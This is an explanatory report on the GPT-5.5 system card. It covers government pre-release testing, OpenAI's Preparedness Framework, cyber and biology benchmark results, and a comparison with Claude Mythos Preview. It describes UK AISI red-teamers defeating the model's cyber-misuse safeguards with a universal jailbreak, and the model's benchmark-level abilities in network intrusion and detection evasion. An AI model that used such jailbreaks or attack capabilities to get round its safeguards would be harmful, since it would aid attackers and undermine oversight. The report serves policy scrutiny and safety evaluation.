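# GPT-5.5's system card, its safeguards and the debate over government testing before release

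## How advanced models were tested before release by spring 2026

GPT-5.5 is a large language model that OpenAI released to paying customers on 23 April 2026. It writes code, operates software and is good at breaking into computer systems. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, says that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, defeated the model's protections against malicious hacking after six hours of expert work. It also says that a configuration problem then kept the institute from checking the final repair. OpenAI still released the model, and critics asked what outside testing is worth if a company can go ahead before the testers have finished.

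### The system card and the Preparedness Framework

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on how it tested the model for safety and what protections the model has. The GPT-5.5 card is just over forty pages long and covers topics from hate speech and medical advice to whether the model deletes a user's files by accident. About half of it deals with the most severe risks. Several outside organisations contributed tests, but readers of the card get their findings in summaries that OpenAI published.

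The severe-risk half follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy the company wrote for itself. Its last revision before GPT-5.5 was on 15 April 2025. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas of ability that could lead to harm on that scale: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. To put an area on the list, the company must see a plausible path to severe harm and be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

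Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing dangers, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if, with tools and no human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. A model is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets.

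The line between High and Critical is not sharp. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a post about its preparations for more capable models, describes High models as ones that could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. A High model may therefore already produce zero-days, but it lacks the breadth and independence of a Critical one, and both are matters of degree. OpenAI sets indicative scores for some of its automated tests, but bases the final rating on a judgement of all the evidence.

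OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and it has secured the model against theft. Under the 2025 text, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

Before a release, OpenAI staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report. If the model is rated High, they also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could occur, which safeguards address each route to harm, how well they work and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI reported that the group found GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

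The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees them and can demand information. The board can reverse a decision if necessary, but nobody outside the company has a say at any stage.

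Under its framework, OpenAI can make three kinds of argument that safeguards are good enough. It can argue that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help it would otherwise refuse). It can argue that monitoring will catch those users before they do harm on an unacceptable scale. Or it can argue that the people with access are trustworthy. It may combine the three, so a successful jailbreak does not by itself put a release in breach of the framework. The argument for release then depends more on how well monitoring and access controls work.

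OpenAI's commitments on outside testing are loose. It promises to have third parties evaluate a model's abilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It makes a similarly conditional promise about safeguards, and does not commit to waiting for a tester's verdict. It does promise to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each tracked area, its reasons for releasing the model and, for High models, information about the safeguards, though it may redact or summarise any of this. The system card contains these disclosures.

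In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit emerging requirements in California and the EU, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. By August the company was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

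Much of the argument over GPT-5.5 depends on two kinds of test that are easy to confuse but need nearly opposite set-ups. Capability tests measure what a model can do, while safeguard tests measure whether the protections around the model stop people from misusing it.

If a model refuses to attack a practice network during a capability test, the tester records a failure without learning whether the model could have succeeded. A determined attacker might find a way around the refusal. OpenAI therefore aims to run these tests on a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, with the strongest settings and the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a better way to elicit them.

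Outside testers also need models that refuse less. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two checkpoints (saved versions of the model) each. One was representative of the version due for launch, and the other had reduced refusals. In hands-on cyber testing, CAISI's specialists used launch versions and switched to the reduced-refusal one when the model declined. Developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

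Safeguards need to be tested on the product as customers will get it, with the refusals switched on and the automatic monitors running. If the company changes the configuration afterwards, the old result no longer applies to the product on sale. This mattered for UK AISI's test, which had shown that one configuration of the safeguards could fail. OpenAI then changed the configuration, and the institute could not say whether the new one would have stopped the same attack.

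Testers usually report the strength of safeguards as the effort needed to break them. In a practice called red-teaming, experts attack the system and record how long they take to succeed. The most serious thing they can find is a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests, so an attacker can reuse it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement of the institute's findings across many models, reports that the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still found a way around the protections of every system they tested. Six hours looks fairly ordinary by comparison, and it gives some indication of the effort an attacker needs but doesn't show whether the developer's repair works.

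Capability scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task. Testers write pass@k for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2, the same model's chance of success is 20% with one attempt, 67% with five and 93% with twelve.

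OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks with one attempt per task (pass@1) and 90.5% with five (pass@5). If all the tasks had been equally hard for the model, its score with five attempts would have been above 99%. The lower score suggests that its failures cluster in a few tasks that it rarely or never solves.

The appropriate number of attempts, k, depends on the attacker. An attacker who can retry in private needs only one success in many attempts, while one whose failure would set off an alarm needs the first attempt to work. OpenAI's tests reflect both situations. For capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text, OpenAI reports pass@12. For CVE-Bench, a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications, it reports pass@1, on the grounds that consistency affects both the cost of an attack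 and the chance of evading detection. In its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, the model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. Scores of 90% on two of these tests therefore cannot be compared without taking k into account.

### The British and American government testers

The British government founded UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, out of a taskforce that had started work that April. In 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and broadened its remit on cyber threats and hostile uses of AI, according to the OECD.

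*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out the UK government's case for the institute. Ministers argued that companies did their own safety research to no common standard, that outsiders could not verify the results, and that only governments could test for national-security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The paper also says that the institute is "not a regulator", is not responsible for release decisions, and does not aim to certify any system as safe. The AI Security Institute later defended independent evaluation on more modest grounds, arguing that an outside evaluator can check a company's claims without sharing the company's conflicts of interest, and that the evaluator's feedback can help make systems safer.

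The AI Security Institute depends on developers for access. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, its staff described "voluntary collaborations" with OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and said both companies had supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Ordinary customers don't get this level of access, and attackers usually wouldn't have it either. Testing was still voluntary in August 2026, when eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had declined to rule out legislation.

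CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up following a 2023 executive order. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first agreements with developers on 29 August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed a framework for giving the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British partner.

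The emphasis changed under the Trump administration. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI. NIST (2025) said CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. By early May 2026, when it signed up three more developers, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST described the resulting improvements as "voluntary".

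Neither institute's arrangements with developers included a power to delay or block a release. Both tested GPT-5.5 before launch. CAISI's published contribution concerned the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. UK AISI tested cyber ability and also attacked the cyber safeguards, so when it could not verify the repair to those safeguards, there was no second government result to rely on.

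### Two ways to release a hacking model

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 a little over two weeks after Anthropic took a very different course with its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. It warned that the consequences for public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread to people not committed to using them safely.

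Anthropic therefore kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work, to give defenders a head start. The launch partners in this scheme, *Project Glasswing*, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic still published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling, as the news report *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported an improvement over earlier models, with marked gains in simulated multi-step attacks.

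OpenAI had been moving towards broad release with added protections. Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag hacking exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December the company said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. That month it also introduced its first safeguards specific to cyber misuse, with GPT-5.2. It then treated both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking as High and continued to strengthen the protections.

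In *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI promised its "strongest set of safeguards to date" and warned that some users might at first find the stricter automatic filters annoying. Security professionals who passed identity checks could apply for fewer restrictions through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Everyone else on a Plus, Pro, Business or Enterprise plan got the filtered model on launch day, and outside developers could build on it the next day.

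As Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported that June, some observers pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This similarity makes the contrast between the two companies' approaches matter more. Anthropic had limited the danger mainly by choosing who could use its model, while OpenAI was relying much more on safeguards that had to prevent misuse by any subscriber.

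## What the cyber tests of GPT-5.5 found

How much OpenAI's safeguards had to block depends on what GPT-5.5 can do without them. OpenAI ran four kinds of cyber test before the launch. UK AISI, CAISI and Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, each ran their own. All of them found GPT-5.5 stronger than earlier OpenAI models, though they differed on how much. It solved nearly all the short exercises but was much less reliable at carrying an attack through a whole simulated network. When OpenAI had it look for new flaws in well-protected real software, it never produced a complete working exploit.

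### Short exercises

OpenAI's capture-the-flag set consists of public challenges that its in-house expert judged to need professional skill. Each solution has to chain at least two exploitation steps, so copying a textbook example won't work. In some challenges the model attacks a web application or a running program. In others it analyzes a compiled program to find the flaw, or breaks the cryptography that protects the hidden text. It works from a Linux machine with common attack tools and issues commands much as a person would.

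OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. GPT-5.5 saturated the test, scoring too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI therefore didn't run the test on GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model set to do more computation in parallel.

That score is easier to reach than it sounds. The usual way to estimate pass@12 from 16 runs is to ask how often 12 runs picked at random from the 16 would include a success. If c of the 16 runs succeeded, the estimate is

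1 − C(16 − c, 12) / C(16, 12),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One success in 16 gives 75% for that challenge and two give 95%. Five or more give 100%, because too few failures remain to fill a selection of twelve. If OpenAI used this formula, a model that fails seven times out of eight can get close to full marks. Solutions to public challenges may also have been in the training data. On a harder internal set, which OpenAI described in its launch post, there was still some room at the top: GPT-5.5 scored 88.1% and GPT-5.4 83.7%.

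CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications in a single attempt. The model gets a general description of the goal, but not the source code or a description of the flaw, and has to probe the application from outside. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks, because it had trouble getting the others to work on its own systems, and averaged the results over three runs. Its experts consider these vulnerabilities fairly straightforward, so the test mainly measures consistency. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than earlier models, which is weak evidence either way about the hardest attacks.

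UK AISI's short tasks go up to a higher level of difficulty. According to OpenAI's card of 23 April, GPT-5.5 solved all the lower-level tasks. On the expert tasks, it scored 66.7% ± 15.9% with one attempt and 90.5% ± 12.9% with five, while GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% ± 19.2% and 71.4% ± 19.8%. The five-attempt scores and margins match 19 and 15 tasks solved out of 21, so GPT-5.5's lead is probably four tasks. The upper end of GPT-5.5's five-attempt range is above 100%, a sign that the simple plus-or-minus formula is unreliable with so few tasks. An exact calculation for 19 out of 21 gives a range of about 70% to 99%. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its short tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error.

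These tasks were already becoming too easy. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, covers six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time too. The tasks that take people longest aren't necessarily the hardest for models, which may be why GPT-5.5 could still fail some expert tasks.

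In Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-5.5 was clearly weakest at evasion, where it succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 98% at simulated network attacks and 92% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It still solved every challenge at least once, including three that GPT-5.4 had never solved.

### Attacks on whole networks

An intruder usually has to get through several machines, collecting passwords and privileges along the way. OpenAI tests whether a model can do this with 15 cyber-range scenarios. Each has an abstract goal, and the model must make its own plan and link several weaknesses to reach it. GPT-5.5 passed 14, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

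The simplest scenarios mainly require using a valid account to reach another machine and gain higher privileges there. GPT-5.5 passed two of the harder ones that both earlier models had failed. In one, it had to discover a network's detection rules and use them to avoid notice, and it was temporarily locked out if it set off too many defences at once. In the other, it had to work its way up through insecure services and stolen credentials. It failed only the scenario that required forging a trusted certificate and tampering with the network's address system to intercept traffic and steal a key. OpenAI attributed the higher pass rate to the model's persistence.

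Irregular's long scenarios, a set called CyScenarioBench, were harder. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 at least once, and GPT-5.4 solved 5. The average success rate rose from 9% to 26%. If that average gives each scenario equal weight, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 41% of its attempts at the scenarios it could solve, compared with about 20% for GPT-5.4, so the improvement came more from reliability than from solving additional scenarios. Irregular also found that the average cost of each success fell by a factor of 2.7, about what one would expect if an attempt cost roughly the same as before and succeeded nearly three times as often. Attackers who pay by the token would care about this drop at least as much as about the number of scenarios solved.

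The longest attack in the card takes place in "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulation of a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex never did. The best result at the time was 3 of 10, which UK AISI had reported for Claude Mythos Preview.

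UK AISI judged from GPT-5.5's success that the model may be able to attack at least small company networks on its own if their security is weak and the attacker already has access. The test network contained weaknesses common in real companies, such as unpatched software and reused passwords. But nobody was defending it, and it lacked many of the security tools that real networks often have. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alert, which was a large advantage because the model had trouble with evasion.

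GPT-5.5 failed on a separate range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. This doesn't necessarily mean it was poor at attacking industrial equipment, because OpenAI doesn't report where it stopped. Mythos Preview failed the same range after getting stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network.

### What ten attempts can show

One success in ten shows that GPT-5.5 can complete the 32-step attack. It gives only a rough idea of how often. A standard way to express the uncertainty is an exact 95% interval, which leaves out success rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. At the low end, one looks for the success rate p at which even a single win in ten attempts would have only a 2.5% chance:

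1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.3%.

At the high end, one looks for the rate at which so few wins would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 45%.

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to nearly half. The same calculation for 3 wins in 10 gives a range of about 7% to 65%.

| Model on the 32-step range | Source | Wins in 10 attempts | Exact 95% interval |
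|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | OpenAI | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | AISI | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | AISI | 6 | 26% to 88% |

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, but comparing the April results directly also gives no reason to think that either GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview was better at this attack. If they were equally good and succeeded four times between them in 20 attempts, the successes would split at least as unevenly as one to three about 58% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling a model that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time, a tester would need about 60 attempts with each. An attempt on this range can use 100 million tokens, so samples of that size get expensive.

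The May results also show that the April gap between the two models meant little. GPT-5.5 now succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview had in April. UK AISI attributed Mythos's improvement to a newer checkpoint but gave no such explanation for GPT-5.5's, which chance alone could explain.

OpenAI's ranges have a different problem, because a model passes a scenario if it wins just one of 16 trials. A model with a 5% chance of winning each trial has a 1 − 0.95^16 = 56% chance of passing, and a pass earns it the same mark as a model that wins every time. A model that fails may still be able to do the task, since zero wins in 16 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 21%. GPT-5.4 failed a scenario about getting around a firewall that both the older GPT-5.3-Codex and the newer GPT-5.5 passed. GPT-5.4 may really have been worse at that task, but a few lucky or unlucky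 runs would produce the same pattern. That scenario is one of the three that separate GPT-5.5's 14 passes from GPT-5.4's 11.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the number of wins in each scenario. UK AISI already has a better measure for its own range, the average number of steps a model completes, which counts partial progress. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps in April, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. OpenAI's card has no such figure for GPT-5.5.

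### How GPT-5.5 compares with Mythos Preview

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were indistinguishable on most of the tests available in April. UK AISI had reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert tasks with one attempt, while GPT-5.5 scored 66.7%, with a margin of error of nearly 16 points. On Irregular's long scenarios, Epoch AI later put Mythos Preview at 29.2%, after checking with Irregular that results from different developers were comparable. GPT-5.5 scored 26%, a small difference on a set of only 11 scenarios.

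Epoch AI, a research group, nonetheless concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploit development, the work of turning a known flaw into a usable attack. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These intervals also overlap, but much less than those from ten attempts at one cyber range.

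Epoch AI gave two reasons why people had thought the models were equally capable. Some early comparisons used an internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the version Anthropic gave to its partners. Many of the benchmarks were also close to saturation. In CyberGym, for example, the model gets a description of an old vulnerability and has to write an input that crashes the program. OpenAI reported scores of 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 79.0% for GPT-5.4 and 73.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI suspects that the test is essentially saturated, partly because its instructions don't make clear that the model must use the flaw described.

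*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a harder test released in May, collects 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each one, the model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. With the companies' misuse filters off and the software's standard defences disabled, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, GPT-5.5 120 times and GPT-5.4 54 times.

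With this many tasks, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Mythos Preview solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 didn't, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview didn't. Two equally good models would show a split this uneven less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The conditions weren't quite equal, though. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and one automatic judge checked its successes, while two checked GPT-5.5's. The ranking also depends on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues counted only exploits of the flaw they had supplied. When attacks through other flaws are included, Mythos Preview reached the target 226 times and GPT-5.5 210 times. On the Linux kernel, the hardest part of the benchmark for most models, GPT-5.5 led 22 to 12.

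When the researchers switched the standard defences back on and reran the successful tasks, GPT-5.5 lost a larger share of its exploits than Mythos Preview did. Mythos Preview kept 45, GPT-5.5 kept 21 and GPT-5.4 kept 3. Mythos Preview was probably the better exploit developer, but with the defences off, GPT-5.5 was closer to it than to GPT-5.4. Observers who called the two models equal overstated their case, but the gap between the models was much smaller than the two companies' release plans would suggest.

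### Searching for new vulnerabilities

In VulnLMP, OpenAI's most open-ended test, the model has to find a vulnerability itself, whereas ExploitGym supplies one. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 the source code of widely used and well-protected software, including browsers, and tools for following many lines of investigation at once. The model had to choose where to look, build its own testing tools, discard false leads and try to turn a bug into something an attacker could use. Some campaigns lasted days.

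Software often crashes for harmless reasons, so OpenAI counted a crash only as a lead. For stronger evidence, the model had to produce a reproducible result with control tests. A separate verifier then had to confirm that the flaw had a real security effect, or at least gave an attacker some control over the program.

GPT-5.5 produced inputs that triggered real bugs, reduced those inputs to their essentials and wrote analyses of the causes. Its best runs found credible memory-safety flaws, in which a program can be made to read or write memory that it shouldn't. In some cases the model gained a degree of control, such as the ability to read protected data, alter it or divert the program's execution. Exploits are built from these abilities, but the model didn't manage on its own to combine them into a complete attack on any real target.

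OpenAI thought the problem was judgement. The model searched widely enough, but was poor at deciding which leads deserved a lot of work, turning crashes into controlled footholds, and recognising bugs that could only crash the program. OpenAI concluded that substantial parts of vulnerability research were becoming easier to automate, and treated VulnLMP as evidence that GPT-5.5's cyber capability was High but not Critical.

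CAISI's results are harder to assess because OpenAI published no numbers for them. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of capture-the-flag challenges and on a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities. But when CAISI's specialists worked with the model directly on finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets, they saw only a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex. That model was two releases old, so one might have expected a larger increase. The difference between the test results and the specialists' impressions may arise because a persistent model can improve a lot on tests that count any eventual success without seeming much more capable to an expert watching it work. CAISI's finding is consistent with OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-5.5 at the level it had already given GPT-5.3-Codex.

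### Why OpenAI chose High and not Critical

The High rating is well supported. Irregular believed GPT-5.5 may remove some bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. That is almost word for word one of the framework's tests for High. Irregular also thought the model could give significant help to a novice or moderately skilled attacker, and some help to a very skilled one. UK AISI's range result is weaker support, because the framework's other test for High involves "reasonably hardened targets" and the range's network was not reasonably hardened.

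Critical also has two alternative conditions, and OpenAI had to rule out both. The first concerns zero-day exploits. OpenAI's argument here rests on VulnLMP, and it is a reasonably strong one when set against each part of the condition:

- *Find vulnerabilities.* GPT-5.5 could do this at least some of the time, even in hardened software.
- *Build working exploits of all severity levels.* It produced none of critical severity. OpenAI's statement covers software "in standard configurations", so it leaves open whether the model built working exploits for lesser flaws or for software with some protections switched off. Neither would have been enough for a Critical rating.
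- *In many hardened critical systems.* It failed in every project OpenAI tried.
- *Without human intervention.* People supervised and redirected the campaigns. This helps OpenAI's case, since the model fell short even with help.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that even a High model may produce working zero-days. GPT-5.5 did not demonstrate this ability in VulnLMP, which suggests it was some distance below the top of the High range.

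OpenAI's argument on the second condition, novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal, is weaker. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios that began with an abstract goal. OpenAI replied that the model was below the threshold because it had limited success at finding and exploiting novel vulnerabilities in other tests. But the framework's wording is "novel strategies", and an attack can be new without using a new vulnerability. An intruder might combine stolen passwords and old flaws in a way that no defender expects. The framework gives new methods of command-and-control, the means by which an attacker directs compromised machines, as an example of a novel operation.

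The outside testers' results are better evidence for the same conclusion. UK AISI saw GPT-5.5 succeed once in ten attempts on a network with no defenders, and Irregular found it lacking in operational security, the habits that keep an attacker from being noticed or traced. A model with those limits would probably struggle against a hardened target. This is an inference, because none of the range tests described in the card had people responding to the attack as it happened.

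A more general objection to both conditions is that OpenAI says its results are only a lower bound on what the model can do. A lower bound is better evidence that a model has reached a threshold than that it hasn't, and to rule out Critical, OpenAI needed to show that the model hadn't reached it.

The size of the problem depends partly on how hard OpenAI tried, but OpenAI doesn't say how many software projects, campaigns or tokens VulnLMP involved. Zero successes in 10 independent campaigns would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%, while zero in 100 would lower the limit to about 4%. A well-funded attacker could accept either rate, though the condition also requires success in many systems.

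UK AISI's results strengthen the objection. Its testers allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and up to 100 million for a range, and performance was still improving at both limits. UK AISI and Irregular had already concluded in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity. UK AISI's later *More compute, more capability* found that about 8% of its short cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed the 32-step range with less than 30 million, so a test capped at 20 million would have shown every model failing to complete the attack.

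OpenAI has a partial answer, which is that VulnLMP used large amounts of computation, and more searching might not have helped much if the model's weakness was judging which leads to pursue. But UK AISI found that extra computation seems to help most where a model can check its own work, such as by testing an exploit. A model that can't tell which lead is promising may be able to compensate by trying them all. OpenAI would have a stronger case if it had shown that VulnLMP results levelled off as computation increased.

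Evidence that came out after launch raised the estimate of GPT-5.5's ability somewhat, but not to near the Critical level. In ExploitGym, 21 of the model's exploits still worked against standard defences, about 2% of the benchmark, and all were for flaws the researchers had given it. With the defences off, GPT-5.5 also reached its target 90 times through flaws other than the intended ones. This shows some ability to find flaws by itself, though the software was out of date and the model may already have known about some of them.

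OpenAI has since reported stronger evidence of Critical cyber capability in another model, Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced tighter controls on the upcoming model because the company could not rule out that it was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating weeks later, after Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built them into a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer, a step GPT-5.5 never managed in VulnLMP.

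## What the tests of biology and AI research ability found

OpenAI also rated GPT-5.5 in the two other areas its framework tracks. It treated the model as High for biological and chemical risk and below High for AI self-improvement. In the biology tests, GPT-5.5 beat most experts on some questions about laboratory work, did worse than GPT-5.4 on others, and scored very poorly when it had to design or select molecules.

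### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for biology

In the April card, OpenAI doesn't explain which results would make a model High. It says only that it is "continuing to treat" GPT-5.5 as it treated GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released in July with the next family of models, gives more of the reasoning. A High model can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

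OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mostly lack practical laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge that scientists gain by doing the work. Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting are therefore relevant to the High threshold, and tests of molecular design are relevant to the Critical threshold. OpenAI showed several of the April scores only in charts, but Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter review of the card, *GPT 5.5*, gives some of them as numbers.

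| Test | Benchmark in the April card | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 22.1%, median expert | Above |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54%, expert consensus | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | 80%, expert consensus | Below (GPT-5.5 Pro: 81.67%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4%, 80th-percentile expert | About 50% |
| Biochemistry | 30-point rise over GPT-5.4 | 1.35-point rise |
| Protein binding | 50% | 0.4% |
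| DNA design | 80% | 13.82% |

The virology test has 350 questions, each describing a laboratory problem followed by four to ten statements. The model must pick every true statement and no false ones, so random guessing would succeed at most one time in 16. Even so, the 22.1% benchmark is low: according to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on such tests, the much older GPT-4o had already matched the median virologist. In July OpenAI used a stricter threshold of 31%, its estimate of the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and every model it tested passed that too.

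ProtocolQA consists of 108 questions about common published laboratory procedures. The question-writers added a serious error to each procedure and described the failed result, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4, and both fell short of the 54% benchmark. OpenAI first called this figure a consensus baseline from 19 scientists with PhDs, but in July described it as the 80th-percentile expert's score. If the later description is right, a model could score below 54% and still beat most of the scientists.

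The tacit-knowledge test has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions, so GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 81.67% corresponds to 49 correct answers, one more than it needed for 80%. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to answer some questions. It scored below 80% when OpenAI excluded those refusals and above 84% when OpenAI counted them as correct. Its true ability probably lies between the two results.

The clearest evidence for a High rating came from TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used, changed several steps in any that had been published, and wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each. Since the procedures aren't available online, the model can't just recall a published answer. According to Mowshowitz, the score rose from 36% for GPT-5.4 to 50% for GPT-5.5, or about 20 more correct answers out of 156.

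GPT-5.5 therefore clearly passed two of the four tests and failed one, while its result on the tacit-knowledge test depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models High on similar evidence, calling the decision precautionary and saying that studies of people working in real laboratories might change its mind. This caution is reasonable because scores are lower bounds on ability, and wrongly rating a model High mostly leads to unnecessary restrictions, while the opposite mistake could leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. But none of the four tests measures how much more a novice could accomplish at a laboratory bench with GPT-5.5's help.

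Less evidence supports the chemical part of the rating. OpenAI concentrates on biology because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses biological tests to rate the combined category. The April card includes a test of general biochemistry but no test of the ability to make or use chemical weapons.

### Biochemistry and molecular design

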